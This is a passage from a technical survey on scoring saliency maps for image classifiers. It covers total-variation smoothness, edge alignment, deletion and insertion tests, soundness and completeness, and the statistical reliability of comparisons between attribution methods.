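Another argument for smoothness is that an optimiser fitting a mask to a model can often find pixels that support a wrong label, as Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) point out in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. In one example, a network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 for a photograph of a bird. Their procedure still found a "frog" mask with an insertion score of 0.71, even with a total variation (TV) penalty.

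They therefore ask for a map for every label and compare its insertion score with the model's original probability. If $f(x,a)$ is the probability of label $a$ and $g(x,a)$ is the insertion score of the map for that label, then, leaving aside cut-offs for very small probabilities,

$$\text{completeness} = \min\!\left(\frac{g(x,a)}{f(x,a)},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\!\left(\frac{f(x,a)}{g(x,a)},\, 1\right)$$

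Completeness is low if the map fails to support a label to which the model assigns high probability, and soundness is low if the map supports a label more strongly than the model's own prediction does. Both scores use the worst label for each image. The term "completeness" here comes from logic, where a complete system can prove every true statement. It is different from the additive property of the same name, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

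In one example, the model labels a photograph "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. With a weak TV penalty, the map for "desktop computer" has an insertion score of 0.29, more than twice the original probability. A penalty ten times stronger lowers this to 0.15, while the score for "desk" falls only from 0.70 to 0.65.

The pattern was similar on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The coarse masks in this table have a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction, and enlarging them to full size makes them smoother.

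| Map | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse mask, strong TV penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Coarse mask, weak TV penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Full-resolution mask, strong TV penalty | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The smoothest masks are much sounder than the others and slightly worse on everything else. But an uninformative map can also score well on soundness, so a high score means little unless completeness is high too. A random map scores 0.69 on soundness, above two of the three optimised masks, because it rarely makes the model confident of anything. Gupta and colleagues also found that reusing the top label's mask for every label, which they call cheating, raised soundness a lot.

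A linear classifier illustrates how smoothing can make a map more faithful. Suppose six inputs contribute 2, −1, 2, −1, 2 and −1 to a score, and a positive total means "boat". The total is 3, so the classifier's answer is "boat". An optimiser that can keep any subset of the inputs could keep only the three −1s and produce misleading evidence for "not boat". If it has to keep two neighbouring inputs, every choice adds up to 1 and supports "boat".

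Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. They shuffle the inputs at random and let the mask mark only one unbroken run of them, so the mask's TV is at most 2. If the runs have a suitable length, then with high probability some run supports the correct label and none supports the wrong one.

The inputs in this proof are shuffled, so neighbouring inputs are unrelated. The restriction works because it leaves the optimiser too few options to find pixels that falsely support a label, whether or not the real evidence is connected. This is a good reason to penalise TV while fitting a mask, but not to blur a finished gradient map, which doesn't come from such a search.

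### What smoothing costs

Besides replacing each downsampling layer with a new path trained to imitate it, Herdt and colleagues tried two other ways of removing checkerboard noise from maps computed in a network's hidden layers. One leaves the network's predictions alone and averages four shifted copies of the gradient at each downsampling layer. The other averages four shifted copies in the forward pass, which changes the predictions too. All three leave the first downsampling layer as it was. These are the average changes for maps made with DeepLIFT:

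| Change | Total variation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New downsampling path | 10.5% lower | 2.14% better | 11.8% worse |
| Averaged gradient | 13.9% lower | 0.84% better | 16.2% worse |
| Averaged forward pass | 17.2% lower | 7.02% worse | 44.2% worse |

The smoother the maps became, the worse they did on deletion. The last row overstates how much smoothing hurts deletion scores, though, because averaging the forward pass damaged the networks, lowering ResNet34's accuracy from 73.3% to 53.3%. The averaged gradient is a cleaner test because it leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Averaging the four shifted copies is the same as a two-by-two blur, which cancels a checkerboard exactly.

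A 16% worse deletion score could still come mostly from the arrangement of the pixels, since the random blobs that Muzellec and colleagues tested scored almost 50% worse than their random dots. Herdt and colleagues' best scores fit this explanation. For ordinary ResNet34 and ResNet50 networks, each of the three gradient-based methods got its best deletion score from the original network and its best insertion score from a smoothed version. Smoothing did worsen a standard score, but these results leave open whether the smoothed maps describe the network less accurately.

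Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the cost without removing any pixels. They treat a smoothed map as the exact gradient of a different, smoother function $\tilde{f}$, and define the explanation gap as

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|_2^2\, dx$$

Since $\tilde{f}$ is usually unknown, they estimate the gap by how much the method changes the map's expected frequency, their measure of fine detail. On a convolutional ReLU network trained on Imagenette, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 (in units of 0.0001). SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104, and Grad-CAM had a gap of 0.097. SmoothGrad's gap was only 0.017 on a ResNet50 and 0.001 on a vision transformer.

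By this definition, the plain gradient is always perfectly faithful, and any smoothing that changes it reduces faithfulness. That is reasonable if the map is meant to describe the model's response to tiny changes, but the gap can be misleading if the map is meant to predict the response to larger ones. In the striped example by Yeh and colleagues, the averaged gradient has a gap but predicts the output better. The estimate also ignores position. Moving a whole map ten pixels to the left, wrapping it round at the border, leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the estimated gap would be zero even though the map now marks the wrong pixels.

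Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, describe a related trade-off for masks that must work on many noisy copies of an image. They prove a lower bound on how much noise a mask can tolerate, and the bound shrinks as the sum of the mask's values grows. They conclude that robust masks contain fewer features and that robustness reduces accuracy. The second conclusion doesn't follow from their other bound, which allows the classification loss to grow with mask size and so gives no reason to expect larger masks to be more accurate.

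### Smoothing the network instead of the map

Training a smoother network and using its plain gradient avoids the explanation gap by definition. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this by rounding off the bend in the ReLU units. The plain gradient's expected frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202, and SmoothGrad then changed it by only another 0.005.

Yeh and colleagues found something similar after adversarial training on MNIST. On the ordinary network, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88. On the adversarially trained network, infidelity was only 0.36 before smoothing, and SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.35. They also derived an upper bound on the gradient's infidelity that depends on how sharply the model curves. If a model has no curvature, the gradient predicts the effect of any change exactly, so averaging cannot improve it.

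Bhusal and colleagues add a blur inside the network. After the first block of layers, they smooth each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$, mix the channels with a learned layer and add the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A))$$

They report that the saliency maps became more stable than with adversarial training alone, without losing faithfulness as measured by ROAD. However, the approach can lower accuracy. On ImageNette, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with both adversarial training and the blur. On CIFAR-10, the blur did not reduce accuracy beyond the ten points already lost to adversarial training. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that smoother networks reached lower validation accuracy.

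These maps may be both smooth and faithful, but they are faithful to the new network. An auditor who has to explain a model already in use can't replace it with one that has a smoother gradient.

### Noise, filter width and the size of the evidence

For a finished map, whether a blur helps depends on how wide the filter is compared with the evidence. Suppose the model relies on a square of pixels, each with importance 1, and the map adds independent noise of standard deviation 1 to every pixel. A square filter of width $n$ lowers the noise to $1/n$. As long as the filter fits inside the evidence, the value at the centre stays at 1. Once the filter is wider than the evidence, it mixes in pixels that don't matter, and a square of width $w$ shrinks to $w^2/n^2$. This table gives the value at the centre divided by the remaining noise:

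| Width of the evidence | No filter | 3 × 3 filter | 9 × 9 filter | 27 × 27 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 pixels | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 pixels | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Smoothing makes a map most faithful when the filter is as wide as the evidence. When the evidence is a single pixel, every filter makes the map less faithful. A filter three times as wide as the square still improves faithfulness for the largest square, but not for the middle one.

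The noise level determines whether smoothing is worthwhile. With a tenth of the noise, every number in the table is ten times larger. Even the single pixel then stands out clearly without a filter, and blurring only spreads it over its neighbours. If the noise is a checkerboard, a two-by-two average removes all of it, so a wider filter adds no benefit.

No single filter width suits every map. Muzellec and colleagues found that the best cut-off differed between attribution methods on the same network, and between ResNets of different sizes with the same method. For gradient × input on one network it was 10 cycles per image, which removes any pattern that repeats more often than about every 22 pixels. This may be fine for a network that recognises a dog by its head, but if the network relies on small print in a corner, as the horse classifier did with its source tag, the filter could make the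 most important part of the map barely visible. A cut-off can be the best on average over 1,280 photographs and still have this problem, because the few images with small evidence hardly affect the average.

Blurring a signed map can also erase an edge that the model uses. A model that detects an edge may respond positively to brightness on one side and negatively to brightness on the other, so the correct values could be +1 and −1 on neighbouring pixels. Averaging them gives zero, and the edge disappears from the map. Taking absolute values first preserves the edge, but then the noise no longer averages to zero either. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean absolute value is about 0.8, so blurring leaves a grey haze over the whole image. The haze doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels much if the noise is equally strong everywhere, but if the noise is stronger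 in textured areas, the blurred map will highlight grass and gravel that the model may not use.

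## How should the three scores be read together?

TV and SATV measure a map's smoothness, and EAS measures its alignment with the image's edges. None of them involves the model, so only the deletion score is direct evidence about faithfulness. The structural scores still help interpret the deletion score, because deletion with black as the replacement value tends to favour rough maps.

Scores should be judged against a baseline. It is reasonable to call a map well structured if its SATV is low and its EAS is well above the image's mean edge strength, which is the chance level. To count as good on deletion, the map should clearly beat both a random deletion order and maps made without the model, on the same images.

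### The four combinations

| Structure | Deletion | Explanations still open | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The map is right; or it outlines the object whatever the class; or it marks far more than the model uses | Delete pixels in the order of another class's map; delete only the lower-ranked part of the bright region |
| Good | Bad | The map marks the wrong region; or the replacement value barely changes the evidence; or the test penalises smooth maps | Use a second replacement value; remove whole patches instead of pixels |
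| Bad | Good | The model uses texture or scattered pixels; or scattered holes would lower the output wherever they were; or the output is unusually sensitive to the particular change made to these pixels | Shuffle the map's values within small blocks; replace pixels with random colours |
| Bad | Bad | The map is mostly noise; or the image contains several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient, so no ranking lowers the output quickly | Search for a better ranking by always removing the patch that lowers the output most |

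Except for the second replacement value and the use of patches, the checks in the last column are inferences from how the scores work, and the studies covered here did not test them in this form.

A map can fit the first row without explaining why the network chose one class over another. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested Guided Backpropagation and the older, related method Deconvolution, whose maps trace the outlines of objects. On ResNet-50, averaged over three datasets, their deletion scores were 0.171 and 0.158. Integrated Gradients scored 0.264, although that average also includes a second network. But the outlines hardly depended on the class. The structural similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random other class was 0.98 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.9999 for Deconvolution, where 1 means identical.

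Noise lowers structural similarity, so a speckled map can seem more class-specific than it is. A deletion test can avoid this problem by measuring the "cat" output while removing pixels in the order given by the "dog" map. If the output falls as quickly as it does with the "cat" map, the "cat" map contains little that is specific to cats.

Deleting only part of the bright region reveals when a map marks too much. In the eight-pixel example, one misleading map scored well throughout because it ranked the right pixel first, but it also marked three background pixels that the model ignored. Removing just those three leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the map should not have marked them. With a real network, this check is less conclusive because an unchanged output could also mean that the remaining pixels are sufficient.

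### When a rough map has a good deletion score

A rough map may be faithful even if it looks like noise. A model that recognises fur or gravel by its texture depends on fine detail spread over a wide area, so a faithful map of it could well be rough. The map would then have poor SATV and EAS because the assumption behind those scores is wrong for this model.

Shuffling a map's values within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels tests whether the exact pixels matter. A speckled map stays about as speckled, and each block still loses the same number of pixels at each deletion step. If the deletion score hardly changes, the map at most marks the right regions, and the scattering of the deleted pixels may account for the rest of the score. If the score gets much worse, the exact pixels matter.

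The deleted pixels may matter for an uninteresting reason, as in the picture of the Greater Swiss Mountain dog, where small changes misled the network without hiding the dog. Replacing the pixels with random colours instead of black can help detect this. If the output fell because turning each pixel black happened to lower it slightly, random colours would raise it at some pixels and lower it at others, so most of the effect should cancel. If the pixels contained evidence that the model depends on, random colours should destroy that evidence too, and the output should still fall.

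One can also test directly whether the model relies on texture by cutting the marked region into small tiles and rearranging them, which destroys the shape but preserves most of the texture. If the output stays high, the model probably relies on texture there, and a rough map becomes more believable.

### A worked case with six methods

Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose paper first appeared as *Axiomatic On-Manifold Shapley via Optimal Generative Flows*, report both kinds of score for six methods. Integrated Gradients, a DDIM method, and their own method, Transport Flow, all add up gradients along a path that ends at the image. The DDIM path comes from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Transport Flow uses a rectified flow, a generative model trained to make such paths nearly straight. It runs the flow backwards from the image to find a noisy starting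 point, then adds up the classifier's gradients along the path back to the image.

The other three are SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the image and randomly chosen references. Both classifiers are ResNet-18 networks. One sorts the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with about 98% accuracy, and the other predicts the gender label of 256-pixel portraits from CelebA-HQ with over 98% accuracy.

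Guided Backpropagation and the DDIM path show how the scores can conflict. Higher is better for EAS, and lower is better for the rest:

| Dataset | Method | SATV | EAS | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Guided Backpropagation | 0.040 | 0.439 | 0.966 | 1.627 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDIM path | 0.073 | 0.119 | 0.444 | 1.360 |
| CelebA-HQ | Guided Backpropagation | 0.001 | 0.385 | 0.222 | 0.475 |
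| CelebA-HQ | DDIM path | 0.003 | 0.147 | 0.175 | 0.897 |

Guided Backpropagation scores better on structure on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scores worse on deletion whether the deleted pixels are replaced with black or blur, which puts it in the second row of the reading table. Because both replacements give a worse score, the choice of replacement is less likely to be the explanation. A map that largely redraws the image's edges would produce this pattern.

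On the portraits, the two replacement values give conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation has the worst score of all six methods with black, but with blur its score is little more than half that of the DDIM path. The blur result may come from the advantage that blur gives to maps that follow edges, or the classifier may really depend on sharp features such as eyelashes or stubble. If the output of an edge detector, scored with the same blur, also got about 0.475, following edges would be enough to explain the result.

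### How large a difference is meaningful?

The deletion scores with black for all six methods are harder to read than they look. The number after each ± is the standard deviation:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM path | 0.444 ± 0.940 | 0.175 ± 0.321 |
| Transport Flow | 0.456 ± 0.967 | 0.184 ± 0.320 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.525 ± 0.923 | 0.216 ± 0.356 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.670 ± 0.965 | 0.188 ± 0.304 |
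| GradientSHAP | 0.691 ± 0.975 | 0.188 ± 0.305 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.966 ± 0.978 | 0.222 ± 0.313 |

On CIFAR-10, the DDIM path leads Transport Flow by 0.012, and the standard deviations are about 80 times as large. These figures alone can't show whether one method is better or the two are equally good. A standard deviation describes how much scores vary from image to image, and an average over many images can be precise even when the scores vary a lot.

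What matters is how much the difference between the two scores varies from image to image. If the standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and the scores have correlation $\rho$ across images, a difference of $d$ exceeds two standard errors once the number of images is about

$$n = \frac{4\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2)}{d^2}$$

For the difference of 0.012, this gives:

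| Correlation between the two methods' scores | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50,500 |
| 0.5 | 25,300 |
| 0.9 | 5,100 |
| 0.99 | 530 |

The benchmark table omits both the correlation and the number of images. The correlation is probably high, since some images are hard to disrupt whichever map is used, but 0.9 and 0.99 lead to very different conclusions. With a correlation of 0.5, even the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would be too small.

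The difference may also be too small to matter. If the scores had a correlation of 0.9 and their differences were normally distributed, the DDIM path would have the better score on only about 51% of images. The larger gap of 0.522 between Guided Backpropagation and the DDIM path would exceed two standard errors with about 27 images, even if the scores were uncorrelated.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim to win on every measure. They describe Transport Flow's deletion scores as competitive, which fits these numbers.

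### Where the improvement comes from

Transport Flow differs from ordinary Integrated Gradients in its starting point and in the shape of its path, so a better score could come from either. Zhang and colleagues separated the two on a subset of CIFAR-10 by drawing a straight line from the starting point that the flow had found:

| Path | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion (higher is better) |
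|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, original reference | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Learned path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Straight line, same starting point as the learned path | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

The straight line from the new starting point has the best deletion scores, and the learned path is ahead on insertion by only 0.0017. The paper concludes that the curve of the path gives no consistent advantage. This comparison has no standard deviations, so even the order of the last two rows is uncertain. The larger improvement with blur seems to come from the starting point.

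Kavak and Wachinger then tested whether the starting point has to match the image. They gave each image a starting point that a generative model had found for a different image. Deletion scores improved in all 12 combinations of three datasets, two classifiers and two generative models. Random noise generated without any model also worked well. Averaged over the datasets and classifiers, a straight-line path from one random noise image had a deletion score of 0.127, compared with 0.136 and 0.156 for the two generative paths.

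Averaging the maps from 16 random noise images gave their best results. It improved deletion from 0.127 to 0.090 and insertion from 0.347 to 0.458, and made the maps visibly less speckled. They filled removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which probably favours rough maps. The better deletion score is therefore fairly good evidence that the less speckled maps are more faithful. Their nine scores don't include TV, which would have shown how much smoother the maps became.

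Zhang and colleagues also report a completeness residual, which has a narrower purpose. The computer approximates the path integral with a finite number of steps $K$, so the values of a map don't add up exactly to the change in output. The residual is the average size of this error over $N$ images:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_i \hat\Psi_i^{(j)} - \big(f(x^{(j)}) - f(\hat{x}_0^{(j)})\big)\Big|$$

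where $\hat\Psi_i^{(j)}$ is the value at pixel $i$ of image $j$ and $\hat{x}_0^{(j)}$ is the starting point. On small photographs of birds, the residual was 1.483 with 10 steps, 0.411 with 50 and 0.101 with 200, or relative errors of 19.3%, 5.3% and 1.3%. It roughly halves when the number of steps doubles, which agrees with an upper bound they prove.

A large residual means that the integration was too coarse and the map needs more steps. A small residual doesn't show that the right pixels got the credit, because shuffling a finished map's values across the image leaves their sum, and so the residual, unchanged.

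### How reliable are the scores from one image to the next?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used methods from psychological testing to check whether removal tests give consistent results. They ranked the saliency methods by their scores on each image, then measured how closely the rankings agreed across images. Their network classified CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy, and they scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. The main score was the average drop in the network's output over the first 100 pixels removed, about a tenth of the image.

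The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Many researchers regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, when they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which most images had ranked low. With random colours and no edge detector it was 0.13.

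These numbers are easier to interpret with only two methods. If there are many images and one method wins on a share $p$ of them, alpha is $(2p-1)^2$. An alpha of 0.37 corresponds to winning on about 80% of images, 0.13 to about 68%, and the threshold of 0.65 to about 90%. Tomsett and colleagues ranked four or five methods, so these percentages are only a rough guide to their results.

Average scores can be reliable even when alpha is low. If one method wins on 55% of 10,000 images, it almost certainly wins more often than not, yet alpha is only 0.01. The averages in this experiment had very narrow confidence intervals. But the method with the best average may not produce the best map for a particular scan or photograph.

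More seriously, removal tests disagreed about which maps are good. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, so that a slow fall in the network's output was good, the usual ranking of the methods reversed. The edge detector now scored best, although it never uses the network. It ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network uses. For individual images, the correlation between the two versions of the test ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP, one of the saliency methods. Filling the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed which method came first.

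Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one set of small images, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Picard and colleagues later confirmed part of this, finding that rankings changed greatly across 11 kinds of replacement on ImageNet. Kavak and Wachinger's averages are more consistent. Across the 13 versions of methods that they tested on every dataset and network, the rank correlation between deletion and insertion is 0.78. The rankings differ most for the absolute gradient, which is last on deletion but sixth on insertion. Many of the 13 are closely related to Integrated Gradients, so the agreement might be weaker for a more varied set.

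Statistical practice has also improved. Kavak and Wachinger compared methods image by image, with at least 1,000 images per dataset. They ran 96 tests, which at the 5% level would produce about five false positives on average if there were no real differences. To correct for this, they used Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/96, the next below 0.05/95, and so on. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reported an effect size with each paired test, which matters because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. They also chose their method's settings on images that they didn't use for the final test.

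### A procedure for comparing maps

These steps address the main ways a deletion score can mislead. Some come directly from published studies, and others are inferences that those studies did not test in this form.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Score maps made without the model | Studies by Tomsett, Muzellec, Gupta, Trędowicz and their colleagues; using the full set together is an inference |
| Score each image with another image's map | Inference |
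| Use two replacement values | Zhang and colleagues; Tomsett and colleagues |
| Compare methods at equal TV | Inference from the blurring experiments of Song and colleagues |
| Report paired differences | Kavak and Wachinger; Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues |
| Test on models with planted evidence | Studies by Domeniconi, Yeh and their colleagues, and by Yona and Greenfeld; planting scattered evidence is an inference |

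A randomisation test should come first, since a map that stays the same when the model's weights change isn't worth scoring further.

The maps made without the model should include an edge detector's output, random blobs, the same blobs broken up into dots, and a blob in the centre. The edge map shows what a method could score by tracing outlines, the blobs and dots show how the map's shape affects the score, and the centred blob shows how position affects it. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a centred blob matched the insertion score of their smoothest mask, so a random blob alone would have been too weak a control.

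Using another image's map is a stricter control. The borrowed map comes from the same method, so it has the typical smoothness, spread and centre bias, but it contains no information about the image being tested. The average TV over a set of images stays the same, because each map is still used once. The amount by which the deletion score improves when each image's own map replaces the borrowed one is the part of the score that depends on matching the map to the image. Swapping maps between images of different classes works best, because two pictures of boats may have the boat in the same place.

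The two replacement values should fail in different ways, as black and blur do. Two shades of grey would give matching results more often, but the match would be weaker evidence because they fail in similar ways.

The paired comparison subtracts one method's score from the other's on each image. The results to report are the average difference with a confidence interval, the standard deviation of the differences, and the share of images on which each method scores better. The last figure is the most useful for a reader with a single image to explain.

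### Comparing methods at equal smoothness

Song and colleagues recommend reporting TV next to a ROAR score. One can go further and make the maps equally smooth before comparing them.

If we first replace each value with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, and give tied pixels their average rank, TV depends only on the ranking, as deletion does.

Suppose a rough map A has a deletion score of 0.12 and a smooth map B has 0.14, where lower is better. A can be compared with B at equal smoothness by blurring it until its TV matches B's. If A still has the better score, its lead doesn't depend on being rough. If its score worsens to 0.17, B is the better map at that level of smoothness. A's original lead may have come from being scattered, or the blur may have destroyed correct detail.

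Adding random noise to B's ranks until its TV equals A's can show whether A's lead comes from scattering or from real fine detail. Like a blur, noise can't add information about the model. If B's score improves to 0.11, scattering alone improves the score by more than A's original lead. If B's score gets worse and A was already ahead, A's fine detail is probably real. The comparison is clearer at several levels of smoothness, because a method may lead at only some of them.

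### Planting the evidence

The surest check is to use a model when we already know what it relies on. Human annotations of an object or a tumour can't establish this because, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, a model may rely on the surroundings. Instead, we can add a small mark to every training image, let the mark alone determine the label, and use the same mix of backgrounds for every class. We can then swap the marks on some test images. If the model's predictions change to match the new marks, we know it relies on them without having to trust a saliency map.

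The map should then place its brightest pixels on the mark. If the mark covers 1% of the image, a random map would put about 1% of its brightest pixels there, which sets the chance level. Varying the mark's size helps because a coarse map can't resolve detail smaller than one grid cell. A 14-by-14 Grad-CAM grid on a 224-pixel image has cells 16 pixels wide. An 8-by-8-pixel mark fills at most a quarter of a cell, so even if the map highlights only the right cell, at least three quarters of the highlighted pixels fall outside the mark.

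Most experiments with planted evidence use a connected clue, such as a circle or a caption, which suits smooth maps. It would be worth planting scattered clues too, for example by adding 200 isolated red and blue dots to each image and letting the more common colour determine the label. The correct map is then a set of dots, and blurring it makes it worse. A score that improves when the correct map is blurred is biased towards smooth maps, and a score that rates a speckled map of a connected clue above a smooth one has the opposite bias. Using both kinds of dataset therefore tests the scores as well as the saliency methods.

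A method that finds planted evidence may still fail on an ordinary classifier, which may combine many weak clues. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find the only clue in an image is unlikely to do better when there are hundreds.

### Why the scores shouldn't be averaged

It is tempting to combine SATV, EAS and deletion into one number. In the example with eight pixels, this would choose the wrong map. The model used only pixel 2, which the faithful spike marked and the object mask left dark. Rescale each score so that 1 is the better of the two structural values, or the best possible deletion score, and 0 is the worse value or the worst possible score:

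| Map | SATV | EAS | Deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object mask | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Faithful spike | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The spike would rank first only if deletion had more than 58% of the total weight. That threshold applies only to this example.

Composites such as ARCC use a harmonic mean to penalize a single bad score, but a harmonic mean makes matters worse when one of the scores is structural. The spike has two zero scores, so its harmonic mean is 0, while the object mask gets 0.55. ARCC includes neither SATV nor EAS, but its penalty for marking a large area also reflects a preference about how a map looks.

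An average also counts twice whatever SATV and EAS both measure, and it hides disagreement between the scores, which is often the most useful result. For example, Guided Backpropagation's scores on the portraits conflict in a way that suggests a specific experiment with an edge detector, and a reader who saw only their average would miss this.

When people need to choose a single map, for instance to show a doctor, it is better to apply the scores in order. The first step is to discard the maps that fail the controls, and the second is to keep those whose deletion scores are practically tied with the best under both replacement values. Of the maps that remain, the smoothest is the best choice because it is the easiest to read.
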